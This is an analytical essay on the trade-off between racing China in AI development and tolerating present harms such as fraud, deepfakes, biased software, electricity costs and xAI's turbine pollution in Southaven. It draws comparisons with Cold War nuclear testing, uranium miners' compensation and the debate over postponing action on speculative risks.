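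Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked in the past under those conditions. Those conditions now seem doubtful, because the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public and can use the same data centres to serve customers and to train the next model.

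Rendall and colleagues are more cautious. They doubt that states would accept the monitoring an agreement might need, and they expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting chips to verify an agreement might therefore work for some years and then fail. Those years could still be valuable if researchers used them to make AI easier to control.

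The result about information in *Racing to the Precipice* affects what inspectors should look for. Each side can hold back more safely if it knows the other has kept its safeguards, but knowing exactly how close the race is could tempt the side that is behind to cut corners. A good inspection system would therefore reveal as much as possible about safeguards and no more than necessary about capabilities, although a test for dangerous abilities inevitably reveals something about both.

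### Chinese reactions to the slowdown proposals

In September 2026, after Amodei called for companies to slow AI development, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times asked several experts about the proposal. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that they saw it as an attempt to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

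Americans have said much the same about China. Nonzero quotes a Microsoft executive who told Vox in 2023 that they did not "believe for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because American ones had. If each side is this sure that the other will cheat, both will cut their safeguards even in the assurance game.

A state newspaper's choice of experts is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think in private. The Foreign Ministry was less dismissive of cooperation. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but said all parties should work together on AI that benefits everyone. According to Transformer, the Wall Street Journal had reported earlier in 2026 that the two governments were considering official talks on AI.

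The suspicion also had a reasonable basis. Amodei had combined his call for a slowdown with demands for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation. An American can defend that combination, because slowing down is less risky when the rival can't easily catch up, but to a Chinese official it looks like a request to accept a permanent disadvantage. An offer that limited American companies first, or let Chinese inspectors check that they had slowed down, would be harder to dismiss as containment, but it would also hurt the United States more if China then refused to join.

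## The present harms and who bears them

To judge whether a month of speed is worth the harm it allows, a government needs some idea of how large the harm is. The FBI counts complaints, campaigners sample images and satellites record pollution, so nobody can sensibly add the results into one total. Some of the harm would continue even if every AI company stopped work tomorrow, because it comes from software that is years old.

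### Fraud, cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 22,000 complaints that involved AI, with reported losses of about $893 million, roughly 4% of all losses reported to it. The true share is probably higher, because many victims never complain, and someone who hears a convincing imitation of their grandson may never learn that a machine made it. But some of the swindlers would have stolen the money without AI, so the figure doesn't show how much harm AI added.

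Most ways of reducing this harm don't involve frontier models. Banks can delay suspicious transfers, and voice-cloning services can check that the speaker consented to the cloning. Phillips quotes Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at New York University, who thinks technology makers should bear some responsibility when criminals use their products to "bilk the American people out of a billion dollars." Such liability might lead a developer to test a model for longer before release. A developer can also add fraud filters to a model already on sale.

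Cyberattacks are different, because testing a model's hacking ability can delay a frontier release, as it did at OpenAI. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but the count doesn't separate them from the rest.

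The British agency found that the attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Holding back the next frontier model would not have stopped these attacks, though it might still prevent worse ones.

Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 about sexual deepfakes, which are fake nude or sexual images of real people. One in 17 said they had been a victim, according to *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). The survey couldn't confirm their answers, but embarrassment probably makes people more likely to hide such an experience than to invent one.

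Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the images that Grok posted over 11 days and estimated that about three million of the full set were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figure for children is extrapolated from only about a hundred images in the sample, and the total may include images of adults who had agreed. By the middle of January, X had restricted Grok's ability to undress real people in pictures. The restriction applied to what a finished product would draw, so it gave the company little reason to slow the training of its next model.

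### Chatbots and automated decisions

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. The estimate covers all ages, and it measures distress among users, not harm from the chatbot. Talking to it may have helped some of them.

Lawsuits describe individual cases but can't show how common they are. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discussed methods with him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. The company has since added parental controls, which hardly affect the training of a frontier model. Changing how a model behaves in long, distressing conversations is harder and may take some researchers away from making the model more capable.

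Errors in automated decisions have even less to do with the race. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that police had wrongly arrested at least eight Americans after facial recognition software matched them to a suspect. The real number is probably larger, since police departments often don't disclose that they used the software. Requiring officers to find independent evidence before making an arrest would take up police time but wouldn't take any time from AI developers.

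Hiring software can discriminate without any applicant noticing. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, gave three language models CVs that were identical except for the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with Black people in 9%. The experiment used openly available models, so it shows that such software can be badly biased but not how many people employers have turned down because of it.

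The clearest figure on benefits comes from Michigan, which used a computer system between 2013 and 2015 to accuse people of unemployment fraud. When the state reviewed about 22,000 of the accusations the system had made without human involvement, it found that 93% were wrong. Michigan later agreed to a $20 million settlement, but some people had already gone bankrupt. The system did not use a frontier model, so a human check would have delayed the accusations without slowing the development of frontier AI.

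### Electricity bills and first jobs

PJM, an electricity grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to make sure enough power will be available in future years. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated what three of these annual auctions would have cost without data centres, and attributed $23.1 billion, about half of the total, to data centres. That is about $115 a year for each person the grid serves, though businesses pay much of it. The figure includes data centres that don't do AI and some not yet built.

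Whether relief for households slows AI development depends on the remedy. A limit on new connections would slow the growth of computing power, while a rule that data centres pay for the power plants and lines they need would mostly cost money. In March 2026 the White House asked AI companies to sign a voluntary pledge to supply or pay for their own power. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* points out that the pledge has no enforcement mechanism and encourages companies to build their own generators, which may protect electricity customers but harm people who live beside the generators.

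The evidence on young workers is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that at least part of the decline has another cause. Higher interest rates and a correction after the 2021 hiring boom are obvious candidates.

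If AI is responsible, the damage may last. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned less for about ten years. Governments could respond with retraining or wage subsidies, neither of which slows AI development. Restrictions on automation might slow development indirectly by reducing what AI companies earn.

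### The gas turbines at Colossus 2

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains Grok at Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Its main power site is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The grid couldn't supply enough electricity on xAI's schedule, so the company brought in portable gas turbines. It had done the same at Colossus 1, an older Memphis data centre. Scientific American reports that an environmental law group flew over that site in 2025 and found 35 turbines while xAI was seeking a permit for 15.

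In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the Southaven turbines would not need air permits. It regarded them as mobile because each sat on a trailer, and as temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). xAI said in January 2026 that it was running 27 turbines. By July the regulator counted 69, and their combined capacity rivalled that of the state's largest power plants. On July 30, just before the first turbines reached the 12-month limit, a state commission agreed that 13 of them could stay until the end of the year and the newest until July 2027. xAI removed the first 11 in August, as Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* reported.

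*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the turbines raised levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs, by about half near the site from April to July 2026. Using satellite readings, the researchers subtracted the level in the surrounding area from the level within 5 km of the turbines, then compared the result with the same hours and days in the two previous years. No other location among the 656 US urban areas they examined had as unusual an increase.

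The evidence that the turbines caused the increase is strong. The increase grew as xAI added turbines, and it extended downwind. Two nearby public power plants could have produced it only by emitting about 75 times as much as they did.

About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, whose government did not authorise the turbines. About 76% are Black, and 27% live below the federal poverty line. The area has no official nitrogen dioxide monitor.

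Qiang and colleagues estimated that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, a loss they valued at $49 million. Nobody can identify these deaths individually. The estimate combines a model of how nitrogen oxides turn into fine particles with earlier research on how many people such particles kill. Using a more recent study of the health effects raises the estimate to about 8.5 deaths a year. Neither estimate includes soot that the turbines emit directly, childhood asthma or the effects of smog.

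The emissions are also uncertain. The estimate assumes that turbines without modern pollution controls emit 0.46 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. A separate satellite study, *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026), inferred about twice that rate, which would make the death estimate too low. However, some figures in the public debate describe what the plant could emit. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) gives more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while Qiang and colleagues estimate that actual emissions from April to July ran at a yearly rate of about 1,900 metric tons.

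The effect near Colossus 1 seems to have been smaller on average. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, working at TIME's request, found that average nitrogen dioxide levels had risen by 3% since the site opened, though peak levels in the immediate area had risen by 79%.

People in Southaven complain at least as much about noise. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant, told Scientific American that it keeps her children awake. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and she doesn't think they could afford to move. Her air monitors recorded fine particles above the federal daily standard about a third of the time, but they can't show how much came from the turbines. She and other residents are suing over lost sleep and falling property values.

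The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act in April 2026. It wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The money would go to the US Treasury, so a victory would not compensate the neighbours.

In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's suit, and on October 19 the court refused. Four days later the department filed a new claim that the suit could not proceed over its objection. According to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), the department argued that the NAACP was threatening "American national, economic, and energy security" and that the armed forces relied on Grok. It cited a declaration that Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets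 in 96 hours. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and let the case go ahead. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

xAI also has a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site. Every speaker at the public hearing opposed it. When the state's permit board approved it in March, an xAI representative said it would "unlock the power needed for the next era of AI innovation in America," according to the Mississippi Free Press. A week earlier, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had promised Trump "a big win for the American people," as E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reported. The NAACP appealed, partly because the permit requires no offsetting cuts by other polluters in an area that already fails federal smog standards. The board upheld the permit in November, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi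 Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*.

These appeals to the national interest coincide with a large commercial interest. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power at the two Colossus sites. Qiang and colleagues' estimate of the yearly damage is little more than one day of those payments.

That comparison helps the Justice Department in one respect, because switching off Colossus 2's main power source would remove a great deal of computing power, including some that a leading developer uses. A race advocate could accept the full estimate of deaths and still think a shutdown would sacrifice too much computing power.

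But xAI could have run cleaner turbines. *Selective catalytic reduction* removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust, and the permit for the permanent plant requires it. Some of the temporary turbines had it. The turbines without it generated 78% of the electricity and emitted 98% of the nitrogen oxides. For the same electricity, a turbine with the equipment emits less than a tenth as much nitrogen oxides as one without it. xAI might have had to wait for more of this equipment, and a wait of several months would have set it back in the race. But the Justice Department's argument about the danger of a shutdown doesn't show that xAI would have had to wait.

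The exemption for temporary turbines also makes the equipment look like a bad investment. The equipment would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost over 30 years, but less than its cost over a single temporary stay. Qiang and colleagues therefore propose emission standards that follow a turbine from site to site. Mississippi has little reason of its own to adopt such a standard, since more than 80% of the estimated deaths occur in other states.

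### Which harms buy speed

The table separates the harms that governments could reduce without slowing frontier development from those that involve a real trade.

| Harm | Who suffers | Who gains from tolerating it | Can anyone repair it? | Does tolerating it speed frontier development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | People who lose savings, and banks that refund them | Swindlers, and companies that save on checks | Partly, through refunds | Hardly, unless a check holds up a release |
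| Cyberattacks | Businesses, public bodies and people whose data leaks | Criminals, and developers that release sooner | Computer systems can recover, but leaked data stays leaked | Yes, if developers skip tests of frontier models |
| Sexual deepfakes | Mostly women and girls | People who make the images or sell the tools | Rarely, because copies survive | No |
| Unsafe chatbots | Vulnerable young people and their families | Companies that want people to keep chatting | Not after a death | A little, if safety work takes researchers' time |
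| Errors in policing, hiring and benefits | People whom software wrongly accuses or rejects | Agencies and employers that save staff time | Money can help, but lost years don't come back | No |
| Turbine pollution | Nearby residents, and people downwind in other states | xAI and its customers | Quieter machines can end the noise, but nothing reverses a death | Yes, if the alternative is waiting for power, but perhaps little if it is cleaner turbines |
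| Higher electricity prices | Households and other businesses | Data centre owners | Yes, through refunds or different tariffs | Yes, if the alternative is a limit on connections, but little if data centres pay |
| Fewer first jobs | Young people in exposed occupations, if AI is the cause | Employers and AI companies | Partly, through training and subsidies | Only indirectly, through AI companies' revenue |

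The real trade-offs between reducing harm and winning the race mostly concern electricity and testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. To reduce most of the other harms, police officers, employers, bankers and designers of consumer products would have to change their behaviour.

### Rules with little bearing on the race

This pattern supports the AI Now Institute's main criticism that technology companies use rivalry with China to resist rules on competition and privacy while seeking more public support for AI. The institute also finds some of the companies' claims about China weak. Companies warn that antitrust enforcement would help Chinese rivals, but Beijing has fined Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies. They also say China has no privacy rules, but it has a growing body of data-protection law. In his 2021 order on competition, President Biden rejected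 the antitrust argument, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization."

The criticism extends to labour rules. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing many rules on hiring software. Its supporters defended it as necessary to beat China, although rules on hiring software barely affect frontier development.

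Antitrust is a harder case than privacy or hiring. Google pays for frontier research partly with profits from its other businesses, so a break-up that separated the two could slow that research. A break-up could also make room for new competitors. Either effect would depend on the details of the break-up, which general warnings about China don't address.

Race advocates complain that many small rules add up, which is fair when the rules apply to the same company. An AI developer that has to block fraud, prevent deepfakes and protect children in fifty slightly different ways may need a large compliance staff. But a rule that delays the Memphis police and another that delays an Ohio bank don't combine to slow a California laboratory. To show that the total delay is large, advocates would have to count the rules that apply to frontier developers.

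Race advocates can also reply that AI benefits the people it harms. Southaven's mayor expected the xAI project to create over 100 jobs and raise about $60 million for local government and schools, according to Scientific American. Memphis has promised to spend a quarter of the property tax from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, on projects near two of the company's sites. A Memphis resident with asthma may also use a chatbot to understand a diagnosis.

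These benefits should be counted, but they count against a safeguard only to the extent that it would take them away. Closing the plant might cost Southaven its revenue, but cleaner turbines would let the city keep most of it while sparing people nearby most of the nitrogen oxides. The benefits also don't always reach the people who breathe the exhaust, since most of those in the worst-affected area live in Tennessee and don't share in Southaven's revenue.

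## Fairness, consent and the example of nuclear testing

Even if dropping a safeguard does more good than harm in total, people in Tennessee who breathe the exhaust from turbines in Mississippi could still ask why they should be the ones to suffer. Nobody can answer them by citing the total, because it would be the same if the harm fell on somebody else.

### Totals and compensation

On the *aggregative* view, the right option is the one with the greatest total benefit, regardless of who benefits and who is harmed. This gives a pensioner in Memphis as much weight as a shareholder in California. A government that ignored totals would sometimes let a hundred people die to spare one. But the view also allows a government to put the harm on the same few people every time, as long as everyone else gains enough.

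In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if no compensation is paid. A stricter test requires the winners to pay it, so that nobody ends up worse off.

The looser test has a reasonable defence. If a government makes hundreds of decisions and different people lose each time, most people will gain in the long run even without compensation, but this defence fails if the same people keep losing.

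In the earlier invented example, dropping a safeguard caused $20 billion of present harm for an expected gain of $100 billion. A gain of that size would let the winners fully compensate the losers and keep $80 billion, but the $100 billion is an average that nobody actually receives. The swindled pensioners lose their savings in every case, while dropping the safeguard changes who wins in only one case out of 100. In the other 99, there is no extra prize to share. Any compensation therefore has to come from taxes or AI companies' revenue, and someone has to set it aside before the race is decided.

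### What each person could reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. On this view, a form of *contractualism*, people object as individuals, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh one serious complaint. Scanlon imagines a worker trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks while millions watch a football match. He thinks we should switch off the transmitter to rescue the man, however many people are watching.

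A race advocate would reply that losing to China is worse than missing part of a match. That is fair, since each citizen would also have a serious objection to conquest, so contractualism doesn't rule out accepting present harms to win the race. But the theory requires comparing what one person loses with how much safer another person becomes, and a month's delay may barely change anyone's chance of living under foreign domination.

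The comparison is harder when nobody knows who will suffer. *Ex ante* contractualists base each person's claim on what that person can expect from the policy, and the strongest individual claim decides, as *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines the view. *Ex post* contractualists look at what eventually happens to people. Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*.

A policy might give a million people $500 each and expose each of them to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Most people would accept those odds, so nobody has much of a complaint on the ex ante view. One person will probably die so that the others can have $500, however, and on the ex post view that person's objection is stronger than anyone else's.

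Both views have awkward results. The ex post view seems to forbid air travel, since it will eventually kill somebody who gained little from it. The ex ante view can reward a government for not finding out who will be harmed. If a blood test showed which person the policy would kill, that person would have a decisive objection, so the government could keep its policy permissible by not offering the test. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to avoid both problems by counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live with. On his view, a family exposed to radiation has a complaint even if they all stay healthy, though a weaker one than a family whose child gets leukaemia.

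*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also does not easily explain why society owes anything to the unlucky. If the odds were fair to everyone beforehand, the person who falls ill seems to have no further claim, though I doubt many victims would accept that.

Both kinds of contractualist can object when one group bears the risk and another gets most of the benefit, because the risk leaves the exposed group with worse prospects even before anyone is harmed. American nuclear testing in Nevada came close to this case.

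### Why the United States tested bombs in Nevada

Between January 1951 and July 1962, the United States exploded 100 nuclear weapons at or above ground level in Nevada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026). Officials argued, much as advocates of an AI race do now, that a rival was catching up and the country couldn't risk delay.

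They had not always thought so. In March 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, decided that a test site inside the country was "not desirable" except in a national emergency, according to *Origins of the Nevada Test Site*, an official history (Fehner and Gosling, 2000). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. In June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea, and the armed forces needed the ships and aircraft that supported American tests in the Pacific.

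The tests had military value. After a 1948 test series in the Pacific proved designs that used scarce material more efficiently, the American stockpile grew from 13 weapons to 50.

A Navy meteorologist had found that winds would carry fallout from the Carolina coast out to sea. But the government would have had to move many of the people who lived there. It already owned a bombing range in Nevada, and only 4,100 people lived downwind within 125 miles of the first location planners considered there, compared with over 15,000 for a site in New Mexico and over 350,000 for one in Utah. Nevada was also convenient for the bomb designers at Los Alamos. A commission paper in IEER's *Excerpts from documents and books* described closeness to the laboratory as so desirable that it "could outweigh partial deficiencies in other respects."

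On the aggregative view, choosing the emptiest suitable place makes sense. It also meant choosing people with little political power, including miners, ranchers, and Western Shoshone and Southern Paiute communities, according to the Mojave Project's *Downwind Upshot-Knothole*. On the Carolina coast, the government would have had to buy people's land before the first explosion. In Nevada it paid nothing to the people living beyond the edge of its range, although the fallout reached them.

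Testing in the Pacific would have put the burden on others. The government had already moved 142 islanders from Enewetak to make room for the 1948 tests.

### What officials knew and what they told residents

In August 1950 a panel that included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller considered the danger from a 25-kiloton bomb. They didn't expect it to hurt anyone, but thought people might receive "perhaps a little more radiation than medical authorities say is absolutely safe." Fermi suggested warning the most exposed residents to stay indoors and take showers. In 1957 the commission exploded a 74-kiloton bomb, about three times as large as the one the panel had considered, though hanging it from a balloon reduced the local fallout.

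President Truman approved the site on December 18, 1950. The next day, officials planning the publicity agreed they wanted to "make the public feel at home with atomic blasts and radiation hazards," according to Fehner and Gosling. Handbills posted near the site in January told residents that the authorities expected no danger outside the range. The first test took place on January 27. In a 1955 booklet, the commission told nearby residents that they were "in a very real sense active participants" in the test programme.

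Much of the harm reached people far from Nevada. Radioactive iodine fell on pastures, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute later estimated that the iodine would cause about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer in the United States, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000. The central estimate is about twelve times the number of people planners had counted downwind, though doctors can usually cure thyroid cancer.

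Families could have avoided much of this exposure. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so keeping children off fresh milk for a few weeks after each test would have removed most of the danger. The commission told photographic companies about fallout in advance because it could fog their film, but it didn't warn parents about milk. Bomb designs had to stay secret, but the Soviet Union would have learned very little from such a warning.

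### The uranium miners

The bombs needed uranium, and in 1948 the commission promised to buy all the ore that American miners could produce. Thousands of men, many of them Navajo, went to work underground in Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico. The mines contained radon, a radioactive gas. European miners in similar conditions had been dying of lung cancer for generations, and doctors had identified the disease in 1879.

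*The Uranium Miners*, by President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), reconstructs what happened next. In January 1951, Public Health Service staff told the commission that American mines probably held enough radon to injure the miners, and that ventilation could fix the problem. But the mine owners controlled access to most of the mines, and to get in, the health researchers agreed not to alarm the miners by warning them.

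In 1952 officials announced they had found "no evidence of health damage from radioactivity." This was true but misleading, because lung cancer takes ten to twenty years to develop and most of the men had worked in the mines for only a few. The first official warning that ACHRE could find dates from 1959, and the federal government had no enforceable radon limit for the mines until 1967. By 1990, 410 of the roughly 4,100 miners in the government's study had died of lung cancer. The expected number was 75, so the excess was about one death for every twelve men.

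It's doubtful that accepting these deaths saved any time. ACHRE found no evidence that officials had left the mines unventilated for national security reasons. Ventilation was fairly cheap, and better conditions might have made it easier to recruit miners. On the other hand, a Colorado mining official reportedly said in 1960 that 98% of mines would have to stop work under one proposed radiation limit, and a judge later accepted that warnings might have driven miners away. But that is a reason to phase in a limit and help pay for fans. Merril Eisenbud, a safety specialist who had worked for the commission, proposed in 1956 that the government raise the price of uranium if mine owners couldn't otherwise afford ventilation.

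The commission had acted quickly on beryllium. It made its suppliers of the metal meet exposure limits, and no more workers fell ill after the limits took effect. Officials were quicker to prevent the harm that the public could see. Beryllium poisoning appeared soon after exposure and got into the newspapers, whereas the miners' cancers took more than a decade to appear.

### Compensation after 39 years

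The miners sued, but in *Begay v. United States* (1984), Judge Copple of the federal district court in Arizona ruled that the government was immune because the law protects its policy choices from such suits. He also wrote that the tragedy "cries for redress" and that Congress should provide it, as the National Research Council's *Legislation and Compensation* (2005) recounts.

The U.S. Congress did so six years later in the *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (1990). It apologised to the miners and to people who had lived downwind, whom it called "unwitting participants" in the tests. Thirty-nine years after the first Nevada test, it offered $100,000 to miners with certain lung diseases and $50,000 to downwind residents with certain cancers. Anyone who accepted the money gave up all other claims against the government over the exposure. Miners also had to document how much radiation they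 had received, which was particularly hard for Navajo miners because many records had never existed or had disappeared.

These payments do not meet the stricter compensation test. Qiang and colleagues valued each death from turbine pollution at about $11 million, more than a hundred times what a dead miner's family could receive. Congress called the payments "partial restitution."

The programme stopped taking new claims in June 2024. The Senate had voted 69 to 30 that March to extend it, but the House had still not voted by December, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *RECA Fact Sheet* (2024). PSR-Arizona's *RECA Passes in Trump's Big Bill* (2025) reports that campaigners say House Speaker Mike Johnson considered the extension too expensive.

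Congress revived the programme on July 4, 2025, in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, from which the Senate had removed the ban on state AI laws three days earlier. The renewal raised payments for downwind residents to $100,000 and covered people in New Mexico who had lived near the first nuclear explosion almost 80 years before. But prices had risen about 2.4-fold since 1990, so the new payment was worth less than the original $50,000 had been in 1990. The miners' payment, still $100,000, had lost more than half its value.

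By August 24, 2026, the government had approved 51,994 compensation claims for about $3.4 billion, and another 41,152 were waiting, according to the Congressional Research Service. Claimants don't have to prove that radiation caused their illness, which is sensible because nobody can tell which cancers it caused. But they must apply by the end of 2027, according to the Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, so people who fall ill after that can't claim. Representative Moylan's office (2026) complains that the programme still excludes some exposed communities.

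### How far the comparison with AI goes

The security case for nuclear testing was stronger than the case for an AI race. The bombing of two cities had demonstrated the weapon's power, the Soviet Union had tested one of its own, and American soldiers were fighting a Soviet ally in Korea. Nobody has yet shown that a lead of a few months in AI would give a country comparable power.

Even so, that case did not justify hiding the danger from residents or leaving the mines unventilated. A government can be right that it needs a technology quickly and still impose harm that doesn't speed its development. The turbines without pollution controls at Southaven may be another example, if xAI could have obtained cleaner ones in time.

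The two cases also differ in who runs the programme. The government carried out the nuclear tests and was the only buyer of the uranium, and its immunity kept the miners from winning in court. Private companies build most AI. People can sue them, and their revenue could pay for compensation, so a 39-year delay would be harder to excuse. However, unlike fallout, AI is also useful to many of the people it harms.

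### The missile gap

The Cold War also gives a reason to be careful about claims that a rival is pulling ahead. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American politicians and Air Force officials warned of a *missile gap*, a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 of them by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. But the United States was ahead. In September 1961, intelligence analysts using satellite photographs put the number of Soviet launchers at only 10 to 25.

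The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, had tended to give the highest estimates. AI companies that warn about China similarly benefit if people believe them. But officials have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. General Leslie Groves, who had led the American project to build the atomic bomb, expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years to match it, but it took four.

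The history is therefore a reason to demand evidence for claims in either direction. Photographs eventually settled the argument about missiles. Epoch AI's satellite estimates provide some similar evidence about data centres, but not about models.

### Three replies from race advocates

A race advocate can say that the people harmed would also suffer if their country lost. This can justify harming a particular person only if their share of the expected benefit exceeds their expected loss. In the earlier example, dropping the safeguard had an expected benefit of $100 billion, or about $290 for each American if shared equally. Someone who faces an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $20,000 to fraud has an expected loss of $20, so they still gain on balance. If the extra chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is $400, which is more than their $290 share.

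The reply can therefore work for harms spread thinly over many people, if tolerating them really does increase speed. It fails for the uranium miners, who would have benefited on balance from working without fans only if it had cut each man's chance of dying in a war by about eight percentage points.

The second reply is that democracies may ask citizens to make sacrifices, as they do when they conscript soldiers. Senator Josh Hawley used this language in his office's *Hawley Secures Historic RECA Expansion in Base Text of ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’* (2025), saying that radiation survivors had "sacrificed their health for our national security." But conscripts know that they are going to war, and elected lawmakers vote in public to draft them. People downwind of the tests and men in the mines did not know that they were making a sacrifice. By the end of December 1950, the commission's chairman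 had only "briefly and generally" mentioned the first Nevada tests to the congressional committee that oversaw him.

The reply would succeed only if a legislature said openly which harms it was asking people to bear and why no less burdensome precaution would do. The legislature would also need a fair way of deciding who bears those harms, and would have to give the people affected a say. Tennessee residents who live near the Southaven turbines cannot vote for the Mississippi officials who allowed the turbines.

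Finally, a government could arrange compensation in advance, as the United States does for vaccines. Since 1988, a tax on each dose has funded payments to people injured by vaccines, who don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A similar levy on AI companies or data centres could compensate people who live near a polluting plant and develop particular illnesses. It would also give companies a reason to prevent the harm, since cleaner turbines might cost less than the levy.

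This reply succeeds only if the fund exists before the harm begins, raises its payments with inflation and stays open long enough for slow diseases to appear. The payments also have to make up for the loss, which may be impossible after a death. And victims have to know they were harmed. A job applicant who never learns that biased software rejected her can't claim from any fund, so she needs someone to check the software before an employer uses it.

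## The case for postponing action on speculative risks

Nobody has yet suffered because AI far more capable than people escaped human control, and perhaps nobody ever will, so a compensation fund would have no victims to pay today. Many people who take fraud and pollution seriously therefore think governments should wait to act on this kind of danger until they know more about it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the most careful version of this case, in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* and in several essays. They object to restricting AI development over a danger whose size nobody knows. Their argument doesn't depend on beating China, and they still want governments to act.

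### Four reasons to wait

The case for postponement starts from the lack of past events on which to base an estimate of the risk. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident because many similar drivers have already had accidents. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can do the same for human extinction caused by AI, because nothing like it has happened. Physics can sometimes help estimate the risk of an unprecedented event. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the risk of an asteroid ending civilisation by extrapolating from thousands of recorded small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

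That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the general forecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the general forecasters said close to zero.

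Forecasters' track records can't show whose estimates of very unlikely dangers are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows the same but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, the first would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. They conclude that governments can't justify burdensome restrictions with such estimates, because a state shouldn't limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject."

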